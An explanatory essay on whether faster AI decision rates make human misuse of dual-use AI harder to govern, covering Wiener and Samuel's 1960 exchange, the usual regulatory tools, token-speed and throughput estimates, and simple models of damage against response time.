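# Faster AI decisions, misuse and the record of dual-use regulation

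## What is the worry about fast machines and dual-use technology?

Dual-use technology serves both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. Examples include nuclear reactors, gene synthesis and encryption, and governments have spent decades trying to keep the benefits of each while making the harms rare. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use, but unlike most of the older technologies, an AI system can select and carry out actions by itself, many times a second. The chips that run these systems keep getting faster and more plentiful, so some people worry that an act of misuse may be over before anyone who could stop it understands what is happening.

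The worry is older than modern AI, and it runs together several ideas that need separating.

### The basic terms

Officials who run export controls use "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military applications. The wider sense, which covers anything with both beneficial and harmful uses, suits AI better, because most fraud and blackmail has nothing to do with armies. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 feature in U.S. News & World Report, Robert Fano, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared computers to kitchen knives, which are tools for eating that can also be weapons, though nobody proposes to ban them for that reason. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a computer, unlike a knife, can take many steps without a person directing each one.

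AI also has far more uses than a knife. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote that it is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". Software that searches programs for security holes helps both defenders who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them. A drone that delivers explosives may differ little from one that delivers parcels.

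Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Someone who has a chatbot write a fake message from a stranger's bank is misusing it. If the same chatbot gives an honest customer a wrong account number and the customer's money goes to the wrong account, the harm may be just as large, but nobody intended it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the first kind of case malicious use and the second a malfunction. They add a third group, systemic risks, for broad effects such as disruption of the labour market. Misuse need not be illegal. Brundage and colleagues count as misuse any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This includes a government's use of AI for surveillance and repression, in which case the same government may also be the regulator.

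Here, a decision means an output of an AI system that selects an action, such as sending a message, running a command or placing an order. A spam filter makes a decision whenever it moves an email to the junk folder. A decision in this sense need not involve deliberation or awareness. A summary of a news article is not a decision, because it leaves the choice of action to someone else. The distinction matters more now that there are AI agents, which the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines as systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks and use tools, with relatively little human intervention.

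The decision rate is the number of decisions made per second, by one system or by all its running copies together. A clerk who sorts one letter every five seconds has a rate of 0.2 decisions per second. A spam filter that needs a hundredth of a second per email has a rate of 100, and a mail company that runs a thousand copies of the filter has a rate of 100,000. The company can raise that total by making each copy faster or by running more copies. Brundage and colleagues use the terms "efficient" and "scalable" for roughly these two properties. A system is efficient if it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies allow it to complete many more instances of the task. Their example is facial recognition, which, once developed, can monitor many camera feeds for much less than the cost of human analysts.

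Response time is the time from the start of a harmful act until someone or something has detected and stopped it. For a stolen bank card, it runs from the thief's first purchase until the bank blocks the card, even if the owner suspected a theft earlier or the police have yet to find the thief. If the bank takes two hours, a thief who buys something every ten minutes makes about a dozen purchases, while software that attempts one purchase a second makes 7,200 attempts.

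Machines can also shorten the response time. Taddeo and Floridi (2018) reported in *Science* that AI security systems can cut the average time to identify and neutralise a cyberattack from 101 days to a few hours. A machine taking one action per second could still take thousands of actions in that time.

### Three kinds of speed

People who call AI fast may mean that a system decides fast, that AI improves fast, or that AI spreads fast.

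Decision speed is the decision rate just described, a property of systems already running on particular hardware. These systems make decisions in seconds or fractions of a second.

The speed of improvement is how quickly new systems can do what earlier ones could not. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more. These figures measure how hard a task AI can manage, not how long the AI takes to do it.

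The speed of spread is how quickly people get and use AI. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer. Use was very uneven, with more than half the population using these systems in some countries and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The total number of users has since passed a billion. Techniques spread quickly too. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks.

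These three are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because all three make governing AI harder and cheaper hardware worsens them all. If research on AI stopped tomorrow and nobody new started using it, existing models would go on making decisions at their present rate, faster chips would raise that rate, and a bank's fraud team would be no better off. By contrast, a program that designs toxic molecules might need a week to produce each answer but improve greatly every few months. Its decision rate would be negligible, yet it could still leave a law out of date within a year. Scholars of regulation call this lag the pacing problem.

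Efficiency and scalability also affect misuse differently. Brundage and colleagues argue that the spread of cheap, efficient systems increases the number of people who can afford to carry out an attack, while scalability lets those who could already attack do so at a much higher rate. Together, these effects can make it worthwhile to attack targets that were previously not worth the trouble. Their main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages tailored to one victim. Such messages work better than generic ones, but researching and writing them takes skilled labour, which has limited how many an attacker can send.

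The people who must keep up with AI have different amounts of time to respond. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. It arises because AI improves quickly, and it plays out over months and years. Someone who has to block a card or disconnect a hacked server has minutes. The World Internet Conference divides harms in a similar way. It recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, sustained monitoring for harms that build up slowly and leave more time to intervene, and testing before use for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse.

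The discussion below is mainly about how fast AI systems make decisions. It covers the systems' improvement and spread where they affect that speed or the time people have to respond.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The classic statement of the worry comes from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, he granted that people might "sooner or later" be able to understand any machine they could build, but argued that this understanding might come too late. Over a limited range of operation, machines act much faster and more precisely than people do. Wiener argued that they can therefore outdo people at a task without surpassing them in intelligence, and may finish it long before anyone understands how they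 did it. Human criticism of what the machine does "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the situation to that of a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react. To prevent disasters, he concluded, human understanding would have to develop in step with the machine's performance.

Wiener then argued that to avert a disaster, a person needs both an action that would change the machine's course and the information that shows when to take it. He gave the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because no signals come back about the position of the limbs. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch cannot tell when to use it if the machine processes its data too quickly for the operator to follow.

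Wiener's other examples are the sorcerer's apprentice, who would have drowned if he had needed to look up the spell that stops the broom, and a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory's owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in the factory happens in milliseconds, but the owner learns about the surplus too slowly for the rate at which bottles pile up. Wiener thought this kind of failure arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales work together, whichever is faster.

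In *Toward Ethical AIED*, a discussion of AI in education, Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes (2022) draw a stronger conclusion from Wiener, that machines keep getting faster and more accurate at specific tasks while human abilities stay comparatively unchanged and slow. On that reading, faster hardware widens the gap every year, at least while the people who watch the machines have no machines to help them.

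Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener within months, in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and called his reply a refutation. Samuel had written IBM's checkers program, and Wiener had cited the company's checkers machines as evidence because they could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. In passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insisted that "a machine is not a genie". He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what somebody has put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to show are either those the programmer specified in advance or ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified.

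Samuel's reply is strong against the idea of a machine with a will of its own, but weaker against what Wiener had written. The genies and brooms in Wiener's article are dangerous because they do exactly what someone told them to do and continue after that person wants them to stop. Samuel's account of where a machine's purposes come from is compatible with every step of the argument about time. Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in view of the good that computers had done. Yet the 1981 paper, which comments on an earlier and more relaxed paper of Wiener's from 1952, lists the computer's increase in speed among the things Wiener had failed to foresee at that date.

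Neither man was writing chiefly about misuse. In Wiener's examples, the machine harms its own owners or operators, who would stop it if they learned of the problem in time. His advice fits that case. When a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, he says, its users should make quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. A fraudster can follow this advice and still do harm, because the harmful purpose is the one the fraudster wants. The victim, who would want the machine stopped, is a stranger who did not start it, may not know it exists and cannot switch it off.

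Samuel's principle has the same gap. If a machine only carries out human intentions, then a machine used by someone who intends harm will carry out that harm at machine speed. The principle can be used to assign blame, but not to catch the act while it is happening. It also covers only one human party, the programmer. A modern AI system usually has at least two, the customer who types the request and the company that built the system, which may have intended only to make a helpful assistant.

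Taddeo and Floridi trace the ethical debate about AI as a new form of agency back to this exchange. The effects of an AI system often result from the actions of many designers, developers and users, so ethical frameworks that punish or reward one individual's intentions work poorly. They favoured models that hold everyone involved responsible regardless of intent, to push each of them to take care. They also wrote that human oversight is insufficient if it deals with problems only after they occur, which is close to Wiener's complaint.

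### The tools of dual-use governance

When asked in 1964 whether anyone should halt computer technology, Fano said this would be like trying to keep a river from the sea. The sensible course, he said, was to build dams and control the flow. In an interview in the same feature, Wiener agreed that people cannot unlearn how to build computers, but said they had restrained technical advances before and need not use a new weapon just because they have made it.

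Governments, companies and professions have a fairly small stock of dams for dual-use technology:

- Secrecy: people who hold dangerous knowledge do not publish it.
- Licensing: nobody may make, own or operate the technology without a permit, which an authority can refuse or withdraw.
- Inspection: outsiders visit sites and check records to see whether the holders are doing what they declared.
- Export control: a government requires approval before listed goods, software or know-how go abroad, and can refuse it because of the destination, the buyer or the intended use.
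- Screening of customers: sellers check who is buying, and for what, before they deliver.
- Professional norms: scientists and engineers agree on what they will not do and teach newcomers the same.
- Liability: those responsible for harm pay for it afterwards, and under strict liability they pay even if they were not at fault.

Most of these measures work before a harmful act, by keeping dual-use technology away from people who would misuse it. Liability applies afterwards, though the prospect of it may deter misuse. Inspection can catch misuse in progress, but only if it is still going on when inspectors arrive.

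In 2018, Brundage and colleagues proposed that AI researchers explore several of these tools for their own field, including risk assessment before publication, central licensing of access to AI systems, stronger professional norms and monitoring of the resources AI depends on. They expected problems with any tool that relies on keeping AI scarce. Powerful computers may be expensive for an attacker to obtain, but software and scientific findings are generally much easier to get.

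## How fast do AI systems decide, and is the rate growing exponentially?

Most AI agents run on language models, which produce text one token at a time. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. An agent writes its decisions in tokens, whether as messages or as commands for other programs, so how fast the model produces tokens limits how fast the agent can decide. Specialised systems such as spam filters can be much faster, but they make only one kind of decision.

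People quote three very different numbers for the speed of AI:

- Clock speed is how many times per second the timer that keeps a chip's circuits in step ticks. For chips that run AI, it is around a billion.
- Serial speed is how many tokens per second one running copy of a model produces in sequence. For large models, it is usually around 50.
- Throughput is how many tokens per second all the copies on a set of hardware produce together. For the world's newest Nvidia chips, it may have been in the billions by the end of 2025.

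Throughput is growing exponentially and more than triples each year. Serial speed rises in jumps when the hardware or method changes, and most users have seen little of that gain. Clock speed is a poor indicator of both throughput and serial speed.

### Why clock speed is misleading

In early 2024, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI argued in the post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* against the idea that AI thinks millions of times faster than humans do. Some people draw that conclusion because synapses in the brain fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second.

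A tick lasts about a nanosecond, which is too short for any useful operation to finish. Erdil's example, the A100, is an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) that needs about 30 ticks to fetch a number from its nearest memory and 200 to 350 to fetch one from the next nearest. A language model's main operation is matrix multiplication, which combines large grids of numbers learned in training with the numbers that represent the text. On an A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

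A large model has to do many of these multiplications in a row. Erdil assumed 100 layers (successive stages of calculation) with two multiplications each, and each multiplication needs the result of the one before. That makes 200 steps of 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds per token, which is 50 tokens per second. Each token takes about 20 million ticks. The model cannot start the next token early, because it depends on the current one.

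The gap between machines and people also varies widely by task. In the discussion below the post, one participant noted that computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but language models write only tens of times faster than a quick typist. Erdil denied that models think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. By one estimate, the brain does about as much arithmetic per second as a top GPU, enough to run a language model at thousands of tokens per second. A reader objected that speed should be measured by how fast a system solves a problem, and that AI clearly produces text and pictures faster than writers and artists do. The reader's measure is better for governing misuse, because a bank trying to stop a fraud needs to know how quickly the next fraudulent message will arrive, not how much arithmetic goes into it.

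### What limits a single copy

The figure of 50 tokens per second was a rough calculation for one chip working efficiently. A company can go faster by splitting a model across several chips, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out how far this can go. In a simple version of the model, the time per token, $T$, on $N$ chips is:

$$T = \max\left(\frac{pP}{NB},\ \frac{2Pb}{NC}\right) + 2Lrh\left(\sqrt{N}-1\right)$$

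The expression $pP/NB$ is the time it takes to read the model from memory. To produce a token, the chips must read all $P$ of the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training). Each parameter takes up $p$ bytes, and each of the $N$ chips reads $B$ bytes per second. Each chip reads only its own share of the parameters, so doubling the number of chips halves this time.

The arithmetic takes $2Pb/NC$ seconds, because each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition for every request, the chips handle a batch of $b$ requests together, and each chip does $C$ operations per second. The formula takes the maximum of the arithmetic and reading times because chips can calculate while they read. A company can therefore add requests to a batch without slowing any of them down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. On an H100, the Nvidia GPU that succeeded the A100, that happens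 at roughly 295 requests.

The rest of the formula is the time the chips spend communicating. When several chips share a multiplication, each has only part of the answer, and they must combine the parts before the next multiplication can begin. This happens $r$ times in each of the model's $L$ layers. If the company arranges the chips well, each exchange involves about $\sqrt{N}$ of them, and passing the results around a ring of that size takes $2(\sqrt{N}-1)$ hops of $h$ seconds each. Unlike the other two times, this one grows as the company adds chips.

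Take a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits (2 bytes) each, 80 layers and 4 communication steps per layer. Let a hop take 1 microsecond and let each chip read 3.35 terabytes per second, as an H100 does. The parameters fill 140 gigabytes, which one chip would need 41.8 milliseconds to read. The communication steps give $Lrh$ = 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond = 0.32 milliseconds. Setting the derivative of $T$ to zero gives the best number of chips:

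$$N^* = \left(\frac{pP}{BLrh}\right)^{2/3} = \left(\frac{41.8}{0.32}\right)^{2/3} \approx 26$$

The table shows what happens above and below that number. It starts at two chips because one H100 cannot hold the model, and its figures apply when the batch is small enough that reading from memory takes longer than arithmetic.

| Chips | Memory reads (ms) | Communication (ms) | Total per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
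|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 21.2 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 82 |

So for this model on this hardware, the limit is about 236 tokens per second, and adding more of the same chips will not raise it. Erdil's own figure for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of this size, is 234. The fastest company serving that model on Nvidia chips in 2024 reached about 150.

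Better chips raise the limit, but by less than one might expect. In the same example, doubling the memory speed raises the limit to about 310 tokens per second, and halving the time per hop raises it to about 364. Erdil therefore concludes that delays between chips matter more than memory speed when a company serves a model at scale. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, likewise compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic.

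The formula is optimistic because it ignores the extra work that long prompts cause, the fixed delay in starting each exchange, and the limit on how much data the links between chips can carry. In Erdil's fuller model, which includes those links, the amount of data that chips exchange grows with the number of requests in the batch. Fast service therefore often means smaller batches, so fewer users share the cost of the hardware.

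Larger models also take longer to produce each token. Erdil found that, as a rule of thumb, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large takes about twice as long. If GPT-4 has the architecture that outside analysts reported, the formula gives a maximum speed of 56 tokens per second, on 173 GPUs.

### How fast single copies run now

Erdil's early 2024 estimate of 50 tokens per second still fitted most leading models more than two years later. In spot checks for Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 ran at 30 to 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. Nvidia had released faster chips since Erdil's estimate, but developers probably used much of the improvement to run larger models. Companies also have little reason to pay for more speed when, by Epoch AI's rough estimate,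 users find 35 tokens per second acceptable.

Services built for speed are much faster. The software developer Simon Willison has tracked them since 2024, and the largest increases in speed in that time have come from new kinds of hardware.

| Date | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Cerebras | 450 | Willison |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Cerebras | 2,000 | Willison |
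| February 2025 | Mistral Large 2 (123B) | Cerebras | over 1,100 | Willison |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas | 17,000 | Willison |

Cerebras, an American chip company, makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, which other companies cut into many chips. Each chip has 44 gigabytes of very fast memory, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on the company's website. A model's parameters stay on the wafers, which largely avoids the slow reads from separate memory that dominate Erdil's formula for small numbers of chips. This is how a 70-billion-parameter model could run much faster than the H100 limit of 236 tokens per second.

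In August 2026, this hardware reached one of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second for a small group of customers. OpenAI said this was up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. The newsletter post *The Sol Also Rises* put the fast setting of OpenAI's coding tool at about 100 tokens per second and that of Claude Opus 4.8 at about 150. The post also suggests that OpenAI may have designed the model to fit the limited memory of Cerebras chips. If so, a company cannot get the same speedup by moving just any existing model to new hardware.

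GPUs have since narrowed the gap. On 1 October 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced a version of the newer GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard one. It gave no speed in tokens per second, but if the standard version generates between 30 and 60, like the models Epoch AI checked, the fast version would reach between 240 and 480. By late November, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, also listed an Ultrafast mode for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

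Taalas, a Canadian start-up, reached 17,000 tokens per second by building a chip around one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model was 19 months old at the time and has only 8 billion parameters, which the company stored in 3 and 6 bits instead of 16. So the highest serial speed on record was reached with a model far weaker than those that run the best agents.

Software can also get around the usual need to generate tokens one at a time. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this can roughly triple output speed. Diffusion models go further by refining a whole block of text over several rounds. Willison recorded 857 tokens per second from Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 and at least 500 from its openly available successor, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026.

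More jumps are likely. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Nvidia already had racks of its new Groq 3 LPX inference hardware in production. OpenAI presented its own inference chip, Jalapeño, that month. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) found in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that, on several leading open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ten ways to reduce delays, including building a model's parameters into the chip, compressing its reasoning and designing programming languages for AI to write. Its author would not be surprised if these together cut the time to write a program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds, but doubts that anyone will need that speed.

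An engineer who works on AI chips argued something similar in the discussion below Erdil's 2024 post. The engineer calculated that AI could run about a million times faster than the brain if every connection in a model had its own circuit. Another participant objected that a single chip built this way would be more than a kilometre across, too wide for light to cross fast enough. The engineer proposed thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but agreed that nobody would build the machine, because slower hardware shared among many users earns more. This economic constraint seems to me the stronger one for now, and it helps explain why ordinary speeds have stayed near 50.

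Each copy decides faster when it generates tokens faster. If a decision takes 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning behind it, GPT-5.6 Sol needs about 19 seconds per decision at standard speed and 1.3 seconds in Ultrafast mode. The Taalas chip would need 0.06 seconds, but the model it runs would often make bad decisions.

### How many decisions can all copies make together?

Throughput escapes the limit in Erdil's formula. Two copies of a model that serve different users have no partial results to exchange, so a company that buys twice as many chips can run twice as many copies at the same speed. The total decision rate is then:

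$$\text{decisions per second} = \frac{\text{throughput (tokens per second)}}{\text{tokens per decision}}$$

Epoch AI estimated the throughput that the world's hardware could support in the last quarter of 2025. It assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip, the newest Nvidia types then in wide use, was running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second. These chips numbered about 3.4 million and provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how long they would take to read each prompt and write 1,000 tokens of output, then adjusted the result to match 111 test runs of a closely related model.

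Output depended heavily on the length of the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, the figure fell to 6 billion, and with 128,000 tokens it fell to 500 million.

At 1,000 tokens per decision, that is between 0.5 million and 20 million decisions per second. The upper figure is about 7,000 decisions a month for every person on earth. Each decision would still take up to half a minute, because no single copy has become faster. At the upper figure, as many as 570 million requests would be in progress at once.

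For shorter decisions, the formula must account for the work of reading the prompt, which doesn't shrink with the output. In the simplest version of Epoch AI's calculation, reading 8,000 tokens takes twice as much arithmetic as writing 1,000. Cutting the output from 1,000 tokens to 100 would therefore raise the number of decisions by only about 43%, rather than tenfold.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing power, but it also treats every chip it counts as available to serve users, when companies need many of them to train new models. Leading closed models may also be larger or smaller than Kimi K2.6. The estimate also measures capacity rather than actual use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second, including prompts as well as output.

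The growth rate of AI decision capacity is less uncertain than its level. Epoch AI found that capacity for a fixed model and prompt length grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, as companies install more chips and each chip improves. If that rate held through 2026, the same kinds of chip and model could make between 1.7 million and 68 million decisions per second by the end of the year. Five years of such growth would multiply capacity about 450 times, if chip supply keeps up and governments do not restrict it. Actual use has grown faster, about tenfold a year, but it cannot outpace capacity for long.

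The total decision rate is therefore growing exponentially unless the number of tokens per decision is growing just as fast. If that number doubled every year, the decision rate would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

### What slows decisions in practice

Many current models write out long reasoning before they act. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which ranks models on a set of demanding tasks, listed the two fastest at 0.6 and 1.1 minutes per task. Both used a low reasoning setting, and the times cover only token generation. Reasoning does not always get longer, though. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied for first place among coding agents while using fewer tokens than any other agent in the ranking (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

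Agents also wait for tools. A coding agent, for example, has to run its program before it can read the error messages. Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of professional office work, and Er reports that Ultrafast mode finished the tasks 5.6 times faster, although it produces tokens up to 14 times faster. If token production was 14 times faster throughout, about 12% of the original time went on steps that faster token production could not shorten. Those steps would take up nearly two thirds of the new, shorter time, and even instantaneous token production would have made the work less than nine times faster.

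Developers can recover part of this lost time because GPT-6 models can keep reasoning or call other tools while one tool is still running. Operating ordinary software by looking at a screen and clicking is still slow. In simulations that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, such tasks took about 40 minutes each, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Faster output is also more expensive. OpenAI's pricing guide *Fast mode* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the standard rate for a setting less extreme than Ultrafast. In February 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic was offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. For a million decisions of 1,000 output tokens each, the Opus output cost $25,000 at normal speed and $150,000 at the higher speed. The same output from Kimi K2.6 cost about $4,000. Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive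 because use is growing faster than capacity, while everyday users move to smaller models that keep improving.

Finally, some decisions have to wait for physical processes. The chip engineer who imagined AI a million times faster than the brain also pointed out that a robot controlled by it would still have motors that move at their old speed and cameras that need time to gather light. Physical processes would limit laboratory research at much smaller speed-ups. An email or a command to a distant server only has to wait for the network.

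## Why would more decisions per second make misuse harder to govern?

AI systems can together make millions of decisions per second, and the number is growing fast. This alone does not show that their misuse is getting harder to govern. The argument needs more premises, and written out in full it goes like this:

1. AI systems together make more decisions per second every year.
2. The share of those decisions that serve misuse does not fall fast enough to cancel the increase.
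3. The average harmful decision does about as much damage as it used to.
4. Response times do not shrink fast enough to make up for the extra harmful decisions.
5. Misuse is harder to govern when it does more damage before anyone stops it.

Conclusion: misuse becomes harder to govern as AI systems make more decisions per second.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. Premise 5 mostly defines "harder to govern", and someone who judges governance by how many offenders end up in court could reject it. The others are empirical, and so far only the first has good evidence.

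Someone misusing faster machines might be able to commit more harmful acts, do more damage before anyone responds, have more chances to learn from failure, and carry out plans with fewer accomplices. These four advantages depend on different facts, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### More harmful acts

Suppose one AI decision in a million serves misuse. The chips that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 could make up to 20 million decisions per second. At that rate, 20 decisions would serve misuse each second, or about 1.7 million a day. If capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year and the share serving misuse stays the same, the daily number rises to about 5.9 million.

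The one-in-a-million share is only an illustration, and the real share might well fall. Most new chips may go to companies that want software written or invoices checked, and criminals may run short of other resources before they run short of computing power. For example, a fraudster with too few bank accounts to receive stolen money gains little from sending ten times as many messages.

Another objection is that laws apply to people and organisations, not to individual decisions. If one fraudster sends a million messages, the police need to find only one person and a court needs to hold only one trial. The courts' workload therefore grows with the number of offenders, which may hardly change when machines get faster.

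That is true as long as someone can trace the decisions to the offender. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, notes that agents have short-lived identities and that the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter them. It recommends that an identifiable party answer for each agent. Criminals have a strong reason to ignore this advice, even if honest companies follow it. Prosecution also comes long after the money has gone.

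### More damage before anyone responds

For a single act of misuse, the simplest model of the damage $D$ is:

$$D = h \times d \times T$$

Here $h$ is the number of harmful decisions per second, $d$ is the damage per decision and $T$ is the response time. Suppose a fraudster's software sends 10 messages per second, and each message costs its recipient 5 cents on average, because nearly everyone ignores it. If the email provider blocks the sender after two hours, or 7,200 seconds, the damage is 10 × $0.05 × 7,200 = $3,600. If the software were ten times faster, the damage would rise to $36,000, and the provider would have to block the sender within 12 minutes to keep it at $3,600. The damage is proportional to each factor, so a filter that stops half the messages reduces it as much as responding in half the time.

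Some harms grow while they last. A computer worm, for example, is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and every machine it infects starts infecting others. If the harmful decision rate starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $\tau$ seconds, the damage is:

$$D = d\int_0^T h_0\,2^{t/\tau}\,dt = \frac{h_0\,d\,\tau}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/\tau}-1\right)$$

The table uses the same starting rate and the same 5 cents per decision, with a doubling time of ten minutes.

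| Response time | Damage if harm is steady | Damage if harm doubles every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $300 | $430 |
| 30 minutes | $900 | $3,000 |
| 1 hour | $1,800 | $27,000 |
| 2 hours | $3,600 | $1,770,000 |

Responding in one hour instead of two halves the steady damage but divides the growing damage by 65. Blocking half the harmful decisions halves the damage in both cases. When harm is doubling, responding ten minutes sooner has the same effect as blocking half the harmful decisions.

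Harm that keeps doubling also looks small at first. After one hour of a two-hour attack, only 1.5% of the damage has happened, so the people in charge may see little reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes how, in early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 while others doubted the worst forecasts because such disasters are rare. The group, which forecasts rapid AI progress, uses this to defend preparing for speculative risks in general. The example also illustrates why it is dangerous to wait for large numbers when harm is doubling.

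Harm can't keep doubling forever. A worm, for example, eventually runs out of vulnerable machines. If the victims in the example above had only $1 million to lose, they would have lost all of it after 112 minutes, and a response at two hours would save nothing.

AI capacity doubles about every seven months, so it barely changes during a two-hour attack. Faster hardware does not by itself make harm double, and the steady formula applies unless the attack spreads by copying itself or recruiting victims. The growth in capacity matters more for responses that take years. If a legislature needed three years to pass a law, capacity would grow to about 39 times its starting level in that time.

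Response times may also get longer as the decision rate rises. Suppose a fraud team can examine 500 alerts a day and starts to receive 1,000. After ten days it has 5,000 unread alerts, and a new one waits ten days for review. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the same mismatch on a larger scale, with human regulators dealing with thousands of transactions while AI agents may have millions of interactions a day. An economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) can allow for a similar effect, in which a technology's harms become harder to mitigate as its use expands.

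More decisions per second make misuse harder to govern if they leave people too little time to act while intervention can still change the outcome, which is the test in *Who Can Say No* (2026). Some writers conclude that people cannot respond in time at all. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike documented an intruder moving between computers on a network in 27 seconds, too little time for a person to notice the problem, evaluate it, escalate it and act. But an intruder who has reached another computer may not yet have stolen anything, so people may still have time to prevent the theft.

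That time depends on how soon damage follows the decision. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to damage into use, initial harm and impact. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write tailored phishing messages, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses. AI can write the messages in seconds, but building a weapon may take years. The manufacturer can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, or plant false documents among the real ones, and neither measure has to work as fast as AI writes the messages.

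Physical steps also slow an attack, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue about biological weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An attacker has to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and needs practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Each step gives others a chance to intervene, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If a plot needs one day of planning and 90 days of laboratory work, instant planning would shorten it by only about 1%.

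The argument from delay is therefore strongest where damage follows quickly and cannot be undone. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for a day, but nobody can make people forget a leaked medical record. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work when agents take consequential, irreversible actions.

### More attempts to learn from failure

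An attacker who makes many attempts is likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in a thousand, a person who makes ten attempts an hour has about a 2% chance of succeeding within two hours. Software that makes one attempt per second has a 99.9% chance in the same time.

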